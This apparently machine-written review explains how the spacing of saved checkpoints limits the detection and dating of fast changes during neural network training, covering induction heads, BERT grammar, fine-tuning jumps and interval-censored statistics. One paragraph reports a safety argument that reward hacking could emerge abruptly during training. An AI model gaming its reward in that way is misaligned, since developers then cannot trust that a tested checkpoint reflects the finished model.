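# Checkpoint spacing and the detection of fast changes in neural network training

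## Training steps, checkpoints and abrupt changes

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Language models range from millions of weights to hundreds of billions. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, often hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers can later study how a network developed by examining its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Developers rarely save a copy at every step, because copies of a large model take up too much storage. Some changes therefore start and finish between two neighbouring checkpoints. The distance between checkpoints, called their spacing, limits what anyone can later find out about such a change, including when it happened.

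### Steps and tokens

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In each round of training, called a step, the training program runs the model on a batch of token sequences from the data and computes the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which shows in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update all the weights once.

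Papers date events in steps or in tokens, so readers often have to convert between them. The number of tokens in a step is the number of sequences in the batch times the context length, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of 16 language models built for research on training. All of them use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. The whole run takes 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens, and step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens.

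The amount of data in a training step varies widely between runs. The largest of the six open language models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) was trained on about 33.5 million tokens per step, sixteen times as many as Pythia. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) includes a small model trained on batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, or 2,048 tokens per step. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would be 2 million tokens apart in that small run, 2.1 billion in Pythia and 33.5 billion in the K2-Horizon run.

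Multiplying the step number by the tokens per step also gives the wrong total when the batch size changes during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied models of up to 13 billion parameters, and in the two largest the number of tokens per step increased after step 2,048. Step numbers can also be ambiguous. The K2 Team trained its largest model in two phases and restarted the step count at the start of the second, so that run has two steps numbered 100,000.

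### What a checkpoint holds

The simplest checkpoint holds only the model's weights, which are enough to run the model, test it and examine its internals. Resuming training as if it had never stopped also requires the optimizer's state, because common optimizers use information from earlier steps. AdamW, which the K2 Team used, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute the next update. These averages make up most of the optimizer's state, which the K2 Team included in the checkpoints it saved during training.

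The team on the same project restarted training without that state when it began the second phase of its largest model. It kept the weights from the first phase but discarded the optimizer's state and switched to a new mixture of data. It then raised the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, from almost zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. Because the data also changed, it is impossible to say how much the missing state affected the later course of the loss. Still, the second phase was not strictly a continuation of the old run, which matters to anyone hoping to recover a lost stretch of training from a checkpoint.

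The training program has to compute the loss at every step anyway, and logging it means storing only one number, whereas the final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. The K2 Team therefore logged the loss at every step. During that model's training, a monitoring program read the latest 35 minutes of the log every half hour to check the run for problems.

The log has the finest time resolution, but it contains only what somebody decided to compute beforehand. With saved weights, researchers can measure things that nobody had thought of during the run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, researchers usually work out how the finished model does some task, define a number that tracks the mechanism responsible, and then compute that number on the earlier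 checkpoints. The number could not have been in the log because nobody knew what to measure until the run was over.

A model can change abruptly while its loss curve stays smooth. The loss is an average over many predictions of different kinds, so a skill that affects few of them barely moves it. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for instance, would be microscopic on the loss curve. Barez and colleagues argue that most abrupt changes are too small to find by looking at the loss.

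### Why training runs write checkpoints

Developers save most checkpoints so that they can recover from hardware failures. A large run uses many processors for weeks, and when one breaks, the whole job usually has to restart from the last checkpoint. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme case, a reinforcement-learning run in which the model trained on its own attempts at tasks and the developers saved every two steps. After a failure on the training side, they had to repeat at most two steps. The K2 Team saved about every 250 steps, partly so that it could return to an earlier state when the loss behaved abnormally.

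Developers also save checkpoints to track whether the model is improving on benchmarks, and they need far fewer copies for that. The K2 Team deleted most of the checkpoints it had saved every 250 steps as the run went on, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

Both purposes favour even spacing. A run that fails loses the work done since the last save, and the amount depends on the interval between saves, whether the run is at step 5,000 or step 500,000. Neither purpose calls for saves in the first thousand steps. A Pythia run that crashed at step 800 with nothing saved would lose about half a percent of its training. Benchmarks also have little to measure that early. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of the smaller Pythia models with different random starting points, and found that the models began to beat random guessing on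 multiple-choice tests only around step 1,000.

Researchers who study learning need checkpoints from early stretches of training that developers can ignore. The same models, for example, started to learn grammatical gender agreement somewhere between steps 100 and 1,000. At the batch size of the largest K2-Horizon model, a run that saves every 5,000 steps has its first trained checkpoint at about 168 billion tokens, long after much of what interests researchers has happened. They therefore often set their own checkpoint schedules. Biderman and colleagues kept 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, ten of them from the first 512 steps. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes training a small transformer from scratch and saving it at high frequency to capture the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every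 50 steps, but had only 14 or 15 of each large model.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied example of a structure that appears quickly during training. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from the tokens with large weights to the current position.

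An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more probable as the next token. The same rule applies to any pair of tokens, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tested a model on a passage in which "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley", and found that the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" as induction heads formed.

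*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that ordinary attention heads learn the rule during standard training. Implementing the rule normally takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies some information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "cat" with that information. Without the earlier head, "sat" and the second "cat" would have nothing in common to match, and in the experiments of Olsson and colleagues, ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads.

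To find such heads, researchers use text in which knowledge of language is no help: a sequence of random tokens, repeated. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends, on the repeat, to the token that followed the previous occurrence. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, a sequence of n random tokens appears twice, and the score of a head is

score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n

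Here α(i, j) is the share of attention the head gives to position j when it processes position i. With n = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the formula takes the attention from position 51 to position 2, does the same for each later position up to 100, and averages the results. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current token would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, repeated 25 random tokens four times, so scores from different papers may not match exactly.

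The score measures where a head attends, but not what the head does with the information. Olsson and colleagues therefore include copying in their definition, meaning that the head must also make the attended token more probable as the output. Both tests need the model's weights, because they involve running the model and measuring what happens inside it.

In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At Pythia's batch size that would be steps 1,192 to 2,384, and van der Wal and colleagues connect the changes they see around step 1,000 with the formation of induction heads. Such conversions are only a rough guide to another run, because both counts depend on batch size. Aoyama and colleagues found that with a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens.

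### Abrupt changes and why they matter

A transition is a change in a model's behaviour or internal structure that is fast compared with the training around it. The formation of induction heads is one example. Researchers also use the terms "phase change" and "phase transition", with little agreement on how sudden the change has to be. Aoyama and colleagues use the term for any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest. Barez and colleagues use it for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous, and they do not assume that behaviour and internals change together.

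In grokking, mostly known from small models trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new ones right. Measurements of the network's internals show that the general solution grows gradually during the period when performance on new examples seems stalled. The choice of metric can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, the score may jump while the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

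A loss spike is a sharp, usually brief jump in the training loss. In one mild case from *K2-Horizon*, the loss was 1.07 for a single step, compared with its usual 0.89. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fast spikes, which a run recovers from, and slow divergences late in training, which are permanent.

Transitions interest researchers partly for practical reasons. When a skill and an internal structure appear in the same short stretch of training, the structure becomes a candidate for the cause of the skill, and researchers can search that stretch instead of the whole run. Olsson and colleagues based much of their case on the finding that the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text improved sharply while induction heads were forming.

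They also give a safety reason. Abilities such as multi-digit addition sometimes form abruptly, so "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" as well. Their example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Earlier researchers had seen it appear abruptly. Induction heads are not themselves dangerous, and the argument shows only that harmful behavior could emerge this way, not how often it does. Still, Barez and colleagues point out that if a little more training can bring a new ability, tests of a checkpoint give limited assurance about the finished model.

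One response would be to watch the model's internals for early signs of a coming change. Barez and colleagues report that almost all the evidence for such signs is retrospective, meaning that researchers already knew what had developed by the end of training when they looked for its beginnings in whatever checkpoints were available.

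## How long the known transitions last

Checkpoints can show the course of a change only if several are saved during it, so the spacing needed depends on how long the change lasts. Researchers have closely timed only a few transitions. The shortest reportedly took a single training step, and others took thousands.

Steps differ so much in size between runs that the ratio of a change's end to its start is useful alongside its length. A change from step 1,000 to step 2,000 has a ratio of 2, and so does one from step 50,000 to step 100,000. The ratio is the same in steps and in tokens if the batch size stays constant within a run.

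### The window for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, so for both changes the ratio of the ending token count to the starting one is about 2.

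The window came 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for their large models. In a run of 300 billion tokens, such as Pythia's, a change lasting 2.5 billion tokens would take up less than 1 percent of training.

The edges of the window are approximate. Olsson and colleagues chose them from the rate at which the in-context score was changing, and they had few snapshots of the large models. Aoyama and colleagues cite the same work for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens, but the work itself gives a different range. The change itself looks robust, because it did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings, and small models also went through it on a different dataset.

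The timing does depend on the architecture. An attention head compares the current token with a vector, called a key, for each earlier token. Olsson and colleagues altered some models so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixing performs the function of the earlier head that an induction head normally relies on. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

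### Predicting the onset from batch and context size

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a way to predict the onset before training starts. They trained small GPT-2-style models, each on one billion tokens of web text. Most had two layers and 50 million weights, and the others had 125 or 350 million. In the smallest models, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16.

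The researchers saved 30 checkpoints of each model, with gaps that widened from 250,000 tokens at the start to 100 million at the end. For each model they plotted the prefix-matching score against training time and fitted three connected straight lines to the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They defined the onset as the point where the first two lines meet, which is one of several possible rules.

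Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, so the team left them out. It added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, which made 35 onsets in all. A regression on the logarithms gave this law:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

U is the step at which induction heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context length. Multiplying both sides by B × C gives the onset in tokens:

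N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch therefore brings the onset forward by 23 percent in steps but puts it back by 55 percent in tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35 percent and adds 30 percent to the tokens. The law gives these onsets for four combinations of batch and context:

| Sequences per batch | Context length | Tokens per step | Onset in steps | Onset in tokens |
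|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 390 | 820 million |
| 512 | 4,096 | 2.1 million | 330 | 690 million |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 33.5 million | 100 | 3.3 billion |

Saving every 1,000 steps would give about ten checkpoints before the onset in the smallest of these runs and none in the other three. If the step count doubled during the rise in Pythia, as it did in Olsson and colleagues' models, the rise would be over by about step 780, and saving every 1,000 steps would produce no checkpoints during it.

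### How far to trust the law

The predicted and observed onsets in tokens have a correlation of .986, but that figure overstates how well the law predicts them. The number of tokens is steps times B × C, so both the predicted and observed values include B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. The fit in steps is a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the law to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, and it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance in the held-out onsets.

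Individual predictions can be off by a third or more. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law predicts onset at step 1,820, but the average over three random seeds was about step 2,870. With 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts step 1,300, but the observed onset was step 970. Chance variation between runs does not explain such errors, because the seeds typically differed by only 2 to 16 percent.

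The prediction of step 390 for Pythia is also imprecise. A second fit, on six configurations with three seeds each, would put it near step 330. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to three other measures of induction, including how often the model correctly completes a repeated pair of tokens. The predictions for Pythia across all four measures range from about step 320 to step 450.

Model size had no measurable effect on the onset of induction heads. The fitted exponent for model size was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. At the ends of that interval, a model ten times larger would form induction heads about 26 percent earlier or 33 percent later, so the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The Pythia models cover the widest range of sizes, but their checkpoints in this part of training are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, too far apart to show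 small differences in timing.

The law is least reliable for very large batches. It was fitted to models trained on between about 500 and 2 million tokens per step, while the largest K2-Horizon model used 33.5 million. The law predicts that induction heads would start to form in that model near step 100 if its batches held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or near step 120 if they held 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so if either prediction is right, the heads started to form before the first save.

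Both figures are probably too early. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences at a context of 1,024 moved the observed onset from about step 970 to step 810, a drop of 16 percent, while the law implies 40 percent. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the onset stops moving once a larger batch no longer improves the gradient. They also discuss signs that long contexts can delay induction heads, because the head has more positions to search. The law also omits the learning rate, which had the same peak value in all the GPT-2 models.

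The law predicts when the rise starts but not how long it lasts. Aoyama and colleagues found that the slope depends on the data. When they chose training passages so that more of them contained a repeated pair of tokens, the score rose more steeply, but the onset did not move significantly. Longer contexts also made the rise steeper, perhaps because they contain more repetitions. Batch size had no clear effect on the slope. Two runs with the same predicted onset could therefore need different checkpoint spacing to show the rise in the same detail.

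### What happens before the onset

The parts of an induction head may develop gradually before the rise in the score. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two labeled images, then a third image of the same class as one of them, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read them from the context.

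The loss plateaued while the model was in effect guessing between the two labels it had seen, then dropped abruptly as induction heads formed. To find out why, Singh and colleagues held selected internal signals at chosen values throughout training and observed how the rest of the network learned. They identified three parts of the mechanism that each developed smoothly, and they propose that the interaction between these parts causes the sudden drop. One part copies the correct label to the output, an operation that many researchers had assumed was easy to learn.

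In the same experiments, networks with only one working head in the second layer still learned the task, but later than the full network did. Extra heads can therefore speed up the change in a very small model, although Aoyama and colleagues saw no effect of size among models with at least eight heads per layer.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a similar build-up in a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. They divided its training into stages with a measure called the local learning coefficient, which requires no prior idea of what the model is learning. The coefficient describes how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without making the loss much worse. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the current weights, then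 for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (a logarithmic factor)

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. A low λ means that many small changes leave the loss almost as it was, which Hoogland and colleagues also interpret as a sign of a simpler model. To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they sampled weight settings around it and measured how far the average loss rose above the checkpoint's own. They then plotted the estimates against the logarithm of training time and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off.

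The boundaries fell at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common three- and four-token sequences and began to use their positions. Heads that attend to the previous token developed mainly from step 6,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, together with in-context learning.

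The last of these stages has a ratio of exactly 2, like the window in Olsson and colleagues' models. The match may be a coincidence, since one group looked for pauses in the learning coefficient and the other for a fast rise in the in-context score. The ratio also depends on what counts as part of the change. It is 2.6 if the previous-token heads are included, because the change then runs from step 6,500 to step 17,000. The heads that later work together began to exchange information even before step 6,500, when there was no measurable sign of this in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

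A stage can also be much longer than the fast change inside it. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. The stage in which it learned to do this ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000, a ratio of 40, but the ability emerged during the first half. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. These later changes are too slow to count as transitions, and widely spaced checkpoints would have been enough to detect them.

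### Grammar in masked language models

BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It develops attention heads that focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this pattern syntactic attention structure. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they studied how it develops by training BERT from scratch with three random seeds. They measured it by using the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on and comparing the guesses with a standard grammatical analysis.

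The structure appeared during a steep drop in the loss, which the paper describes as "consistently spanning 20K-30K timesteps of training". This could mean that the drop lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, or that it ran from step 20,000 to step 30,000. Each batch held 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, so the drop either lasted 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens or began at 2.6 billion and ended at 3.9 billion. In the second case, the ratio would be 1.5. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its batch size gives 13 billion.)

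The drop contained two shorter changes. First the attention score rose sharply and levelled off while the loss kept falling. Then the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the first jump over 5,000 steps, or about 655 million tokens. One checkpoint before the drop and one after it would show that both changes had happened, but not which came first.

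Chen and colleagues argue that the grammatical skills depend on the attention structure, so the order matters. They tested this by adding a penalty to the loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither change clearly appeared and the model did worse on BLiMP. When they removed it early enough, the attention structure appeared sooner than in normal training. Keeping the penalty on longer delayed and weakened the jump, and eventually prevented it. Changing the loss function can therefore move this transition even when the batch and context sizes stay the same.

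### Changes within a few steps of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialized dataset, and a few dozen steps can alter the model's behaviour. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured such changes after every step. They fine-tuned small language models on ten hand-picked sentences, each with a correct last word and a near-synonym as a rival. For example, "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet" had "longing" as the correct ending and "yearning" as the rival.

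They scored each sentence with a formula that takes account of how similar the words are:

score = Σ p(i) × [G(i, correct)² − G(i, rival)²]

The sum runs over the likely next tokens. Here p(i) is the probability of token i, and G is the similarity between the vectors that represent two tokens in the model, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means the correct word is ahead.

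In a model with 360 million weights, the score for "longing" hardly changed until step 9, when it jumped by a reported 0.69, about 34 times the average change per step. The probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. On another sentence, in which "purpose" competed with "meaning", the model improved gradually from the start. Anyone who compared only the models before and after the 50 steps would have seen the correct word take the lead in both sentences, but not that the change was sudden in one and gradual in the other.

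The softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the tokens into probabilities, cannot fully explain the jump. For the probability of "longing" to go from 0.5 to 0.95, its raw score has to rise by about 2.9 relative to the other tokens combined. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni argue that the softmax produces the jump, and they found that the gap between the two words' scores grew by only 0.009 at step 9, as smoothly as before. But their measure of the gap ignores the lengths of the token vectors, so it does not show that the actual raw scores changed smoothly.

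The size of the jump is uncertain as well. The paper also reports the score rising from −0.1 to +0.95, a change of 1.05. Neither figure fits the formula, because the two words have a similarity of 0.847, and with a probability of 0.95 on "longing" the score could be at most about 0.3. The experiment still suggests that a preference can change within a single step, but somebody should repeat it before relying on the exact numbers.

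How suddenly the preference changed also depended on the training method and the learning rate. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, the preference changed gradually for every sentence in the same model. The largest change in a single step was 0.023, and "longing" did not overtake its rival within 50 steps. With full fine-tuning, "purpose" improved gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 but jumped at 0.00003. A save interval short enough for one fine-tuning run may therefore be too long for another on the same data.

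### Durations compared

The number of steps the changes last varies far more than their ratios do, although both depend on where researchers put the start and the end. The table leaves out loss spikes because it covers only changes that a model learned.

| Change | Steps | Tokens | End ÷ start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning, models of several sizes | Depends on batch size | 2.5 to 5 billion | 2 | Olsson and colleagues |
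| Common token sequences, 3-million-weight model | 900 to 6,500 | – | 7.2 | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Previous-token heads, same model | 6,500 to 8,500, continuing into the next stage | – | 1.3 or more | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Induction heads, same model | 8,500 to 17,000 | – | 2 | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Loss drop with grammatical attention, BERT | 20,000 to 30,000 (length or position) | 2.6 to 3.9 billion (length or position) | 1.5 if these are positions | Chen and colleagues |
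| Preference for "longing", full fine-tuning | 1, at step 9 | One short sentence per step | About 1.1 | Prakash and Dontabhaktuni |

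## What saved checkpoints can show about when a change happened

Suppose a model has no induction head at step 1,000 and has one at step 2,000, with no checkpoint in between. The head formed somewhere in those 1,000 steps, and narrowing this down from the two checkpoints requires an assumption about how it formed. The neighbouring checkpoints on either side of a change are called its bracket. Papers still tend to date a change to a single step. Researchers use several rules to choose that step, and when checkpoints are far apart, the rules can disagree by the full width of the bracket.

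### Limits that hold for any method

Call the spacing D, and take a change that lasts once it has happened. The simplest date for it is the first checkpoint that has it. This date is late by anything from 0 to D steps, and by D/2 on average. The midpoint of the bracket is off by at most D/2 in either direction, and its root-mean-square error is

√[(1/D) × ∫ x² dx, with x from −D/2 to D/2] = D/√12, or about 0.29 × D

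If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the first checkpoint that shows a change comes on average 500 steps after the change began. The midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one estimates the onset with a root-mean-square error of 289 steps. Both figures assume that the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two checkpoints. For a single change in a single run, only the maximum errors are certain, which are 1,000 steps for the first checkpoint and 500 for the midpoint.

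A temporary event is harder to catch. If checkpoints are D steps apart and the event lasts d steps, where d is less than D, the probability that a checkpoint falls inside it is d/D. The mild loss spike in the K2-Horizon run lasted one step, so with saves 250 steps apart, the chance of a checkpoint landing on it was 1 in 250. To be sure of n checkpoints during a change that lasts d steps, developers need to save at least every d/n steps.

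Saved checkpoints show the order of two changes only if a checkpoint falls between their onsets. If the onsets are s steps apart and the checkpoints are D steps apart, with s less than D, the probability of this is s/D. For onsets 100 steps apart and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, it is 10 percent. The other 90 percent of the time, both changes first appear at the same checkpoint and can be mistaken for a single event.

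Wide spacing also hides how steep a change was. If a metric rises by h within one bracket of length D, the measured slope is h/D whether the metric jumped in a single step or climbed through the whole bracket. The true maximum slope is at least h/D and may be far higher. So although a steep line between two checkpoints is good evidence of a fast change, a shallow line is not evidence that the change was slow.

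Path length is the total distance a metric (or the weights themselves) travelled during training. Researchers can estimate it by adding up the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, which gives a lower bound. If a score goes from 0 to 0.6 and back to 0.2 between two neighbouring checkpoints, it has moved 1.0 in total, but the distance measured from the checkpoints is only 0.2. Deleting checkpoints either lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged.

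### One curve at three spacings

An invented example makes the sizes of these errors concrete. Let a score follow the S-shaped curve

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 1,220)/50))

It reaches 0.1 at step 1,110, 0.5 at step 1,220 and 0.9 at step 1,330. At its steepest it rises by 0.005 per step. The table shows what a researcher would see with checkpoints saved at every multiple of 50, 500 or 1,000 steps.

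| Spacing | Checkpoints with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | Bracket for a score of 0.5 | First checkpoint above 0.5 | Midpoint of bracket | Steepest visible slope per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1,200 to 1,250 | 1,250 (30 late) | 1,225 (5 late) | 0.0049 |
| 500 | 0 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 1,500 (280 late) | 1,250 (30 late) | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,000 (780 late) | 1,500 (280 late) | 0.0010 |

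The midpoint is a good estimate at a spacing of 500 only because the curve happens to cross 0.5 near the middle of the bracket. At a spacing of 1,000, the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 score 0.01 and 1.00. A straight climb between them or a jump at step 1,900 would give practically the same two scores.

### Interval censoring

Checkpoints can show that a change happened between two saves, but not exactly when. Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem for decades. A scan can show that a tumour has returned since the previous scan, but not on which day. Both cases produce interval-censored data, which Du and Sun (2021) define in *Statistical analysis of interval-censored failure time data* as event times known only to lie in an interval.

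Many medical studies treat the midpoint between visits or the date of the detecting visit as the true date of onset, and the choice can change the result. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* includes an analysis of 285 cases of cognitive impairment detected at visits about 92 days apart. With midpoint dates, recent use of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) was associated with a 47 percent higher rate of impairment. With visit dates, the rate was 21 percent higher, and the confidence interval included no effect.

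Another problem with treating midpoints as known dates is that it makes confidence intervals too narrow, according to *pammtools* (2018), which describes a software package for such analyses. The estimates are biased too when the brackets are wide compared with how fast the risk changes. *A unified nonparametric fiducial approach to interval-censored data* (2021) cites simulations by Law and Brookmeyer in which midpoint dating also gave statistical tests the wrong false positive rate.

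Statisticians can avoid inventing dates by working with the brackets directly. *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* (2025) compares midpoint and right-endpoint dating with Turnbull's method, which looks for the distribution of event times that makes the observed brackets most probable. If F(t) is the share of events that have happened by time t, and event i has the bracket from l(i) to r(i), the method maximizes the product

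[F(r(1)) − F(l(1))] × [F(r(2)) − F(l(2))] × … × [F(r(n)) − F(l(n))]

This adds nothing for a single training run, where the answer is just the interval between the last checkpoint before the change and the first one after it, but it is useful when researchers compare onsets across many runs, especially runs with different save schedules. If one group of runs has checkpoints every 200 steps and another every 1,000, dating each change by the first checkpoint that shows it will put the second group's onsets 400 steps later on average, even when the true onsets are identical. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* warns of the same bias when scan intervals differ between treatment groups, and recommends recording both ends of every interval.

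These methods usually assume that the bracket gives no information about the event time except that the event happened inside it. This holds for a fixed save schedule but not for a training program that saves whenever the loss jumps, because the timing of the saves then depends on the model's behavior.

### Daily records of infants' skills

Developmental psychologists have used real data to measure how infrequent observation distorts the record of a change. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008), parents of eleven infants noted every day which of 32 motor skills, such as standing or crawling, their child had performed. This gave 261 usable day-by-day records, each tracking one skill in one infant. The researchers then deleted days to simulate observations made every 2 to 31 days, tried every possible starting day, and filled each gap with the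 last observed value.

In the daily records, most skills appeared and disappeared before they settled. Only 16 percent of the records had a single switch from absent to present, but 93 percent seemed to when observations were monthly. The average number of switches fell from 11.7 with daily observations to 2.5 with weekly and 1.2 with monthly observations. For a skill recorded as 0 or 1, the number of switches is the path length, so these figures show how loose the lower bound can get.

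To date the onset of a skill that comes and goes, Adolph and colleagues used a running total:

A(t) = E(t) + 0.8 × A(t − 1)

E(t) is 1 on days when the infant performed the skill and 0 otherwise. Daily performance raises A towards 5, and A takes seven days in a row to pass 3.75 from zero. Once A had passed 3.75, the researchers took the day it began rising as the onset. With observations every 30 days, the estimated onset was off by 15 days on average, and 59 percent of the estimates were late. With observations every two days, about 20 percent were late and 20 percent were early.

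The average error of 15 days equals D/2 partly by chance. The researchers had shuffled the days within two-week blocks to create more test cases, and the shuffling alone caused an average error of 4.3 days. The drift towards late dates is more informative because it results from carrying the last observation forward, which has the same effect as dating a change by the first checkpoint that has it.

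Wide spacing between observations makes change in a continuous measurement look more gradual than it was, whereas it makes change in a yes-or-no record look more abrupt. Adolph and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers measured children's height every day and found growth of up to 1.65 centimetres in one day, followed by days or weeks of none. Yearly measurements give the smooth curve of a standard growth chart. Similarly, a researcher who records whether a network has an induction head will see a step, and a colleague who plots the prefix-matching score from the same checkpoints will see a ramp, so neither shape is evidence of how abrupt the change was.

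The Nyquist–Shannon theorem guarantees that a signal can be reconstructed from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Adolph and colleagues point out that applying the theorem requires knowing that frequency beforehand, which developmental researchers do not. Researchers deciding how often to save checkpoints have the same problem, and a sudden jump has no highest frequency, so no checkpoint spacing would meet the theorem's condition.

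### Threshold crossings and greatest acceleration

Researchers often date a change in training to the first checkpoint at which a metric passes a chosen threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used this rule for induction heads and for attention to grammatically related words. They wanted to know why a model's predictions match human reading times best early in training and less well later. In most of their data, the best match came close to the transition, across models whose transitions differed in timing by up to three orders of magnitude. If the checkpoints on either side of a transition are a factor of two apart, the uncertainty in its timing has little effect on a comparison over such a range.

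The estimated time of a change depends on the threshold used to detect it. In the invented curve, thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 place the change at steps 1,110, 1,220 and 1,330 if every step is saved. At a spacing of 1,000 steps, all three place it at step 2,000, which makes the estimate look less sensitive to the threshold than it is.

Noise can make the rule date a change too early, because a single high reading before the real change is enough to trigger it. If each earlier checkpoint independently has a 1 percent chance of a false crossing, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent with ten checkpoints and 63 percent with a hundred. More frequent saving can therefore make the rule less reliable, unless researchers require the metric to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints.

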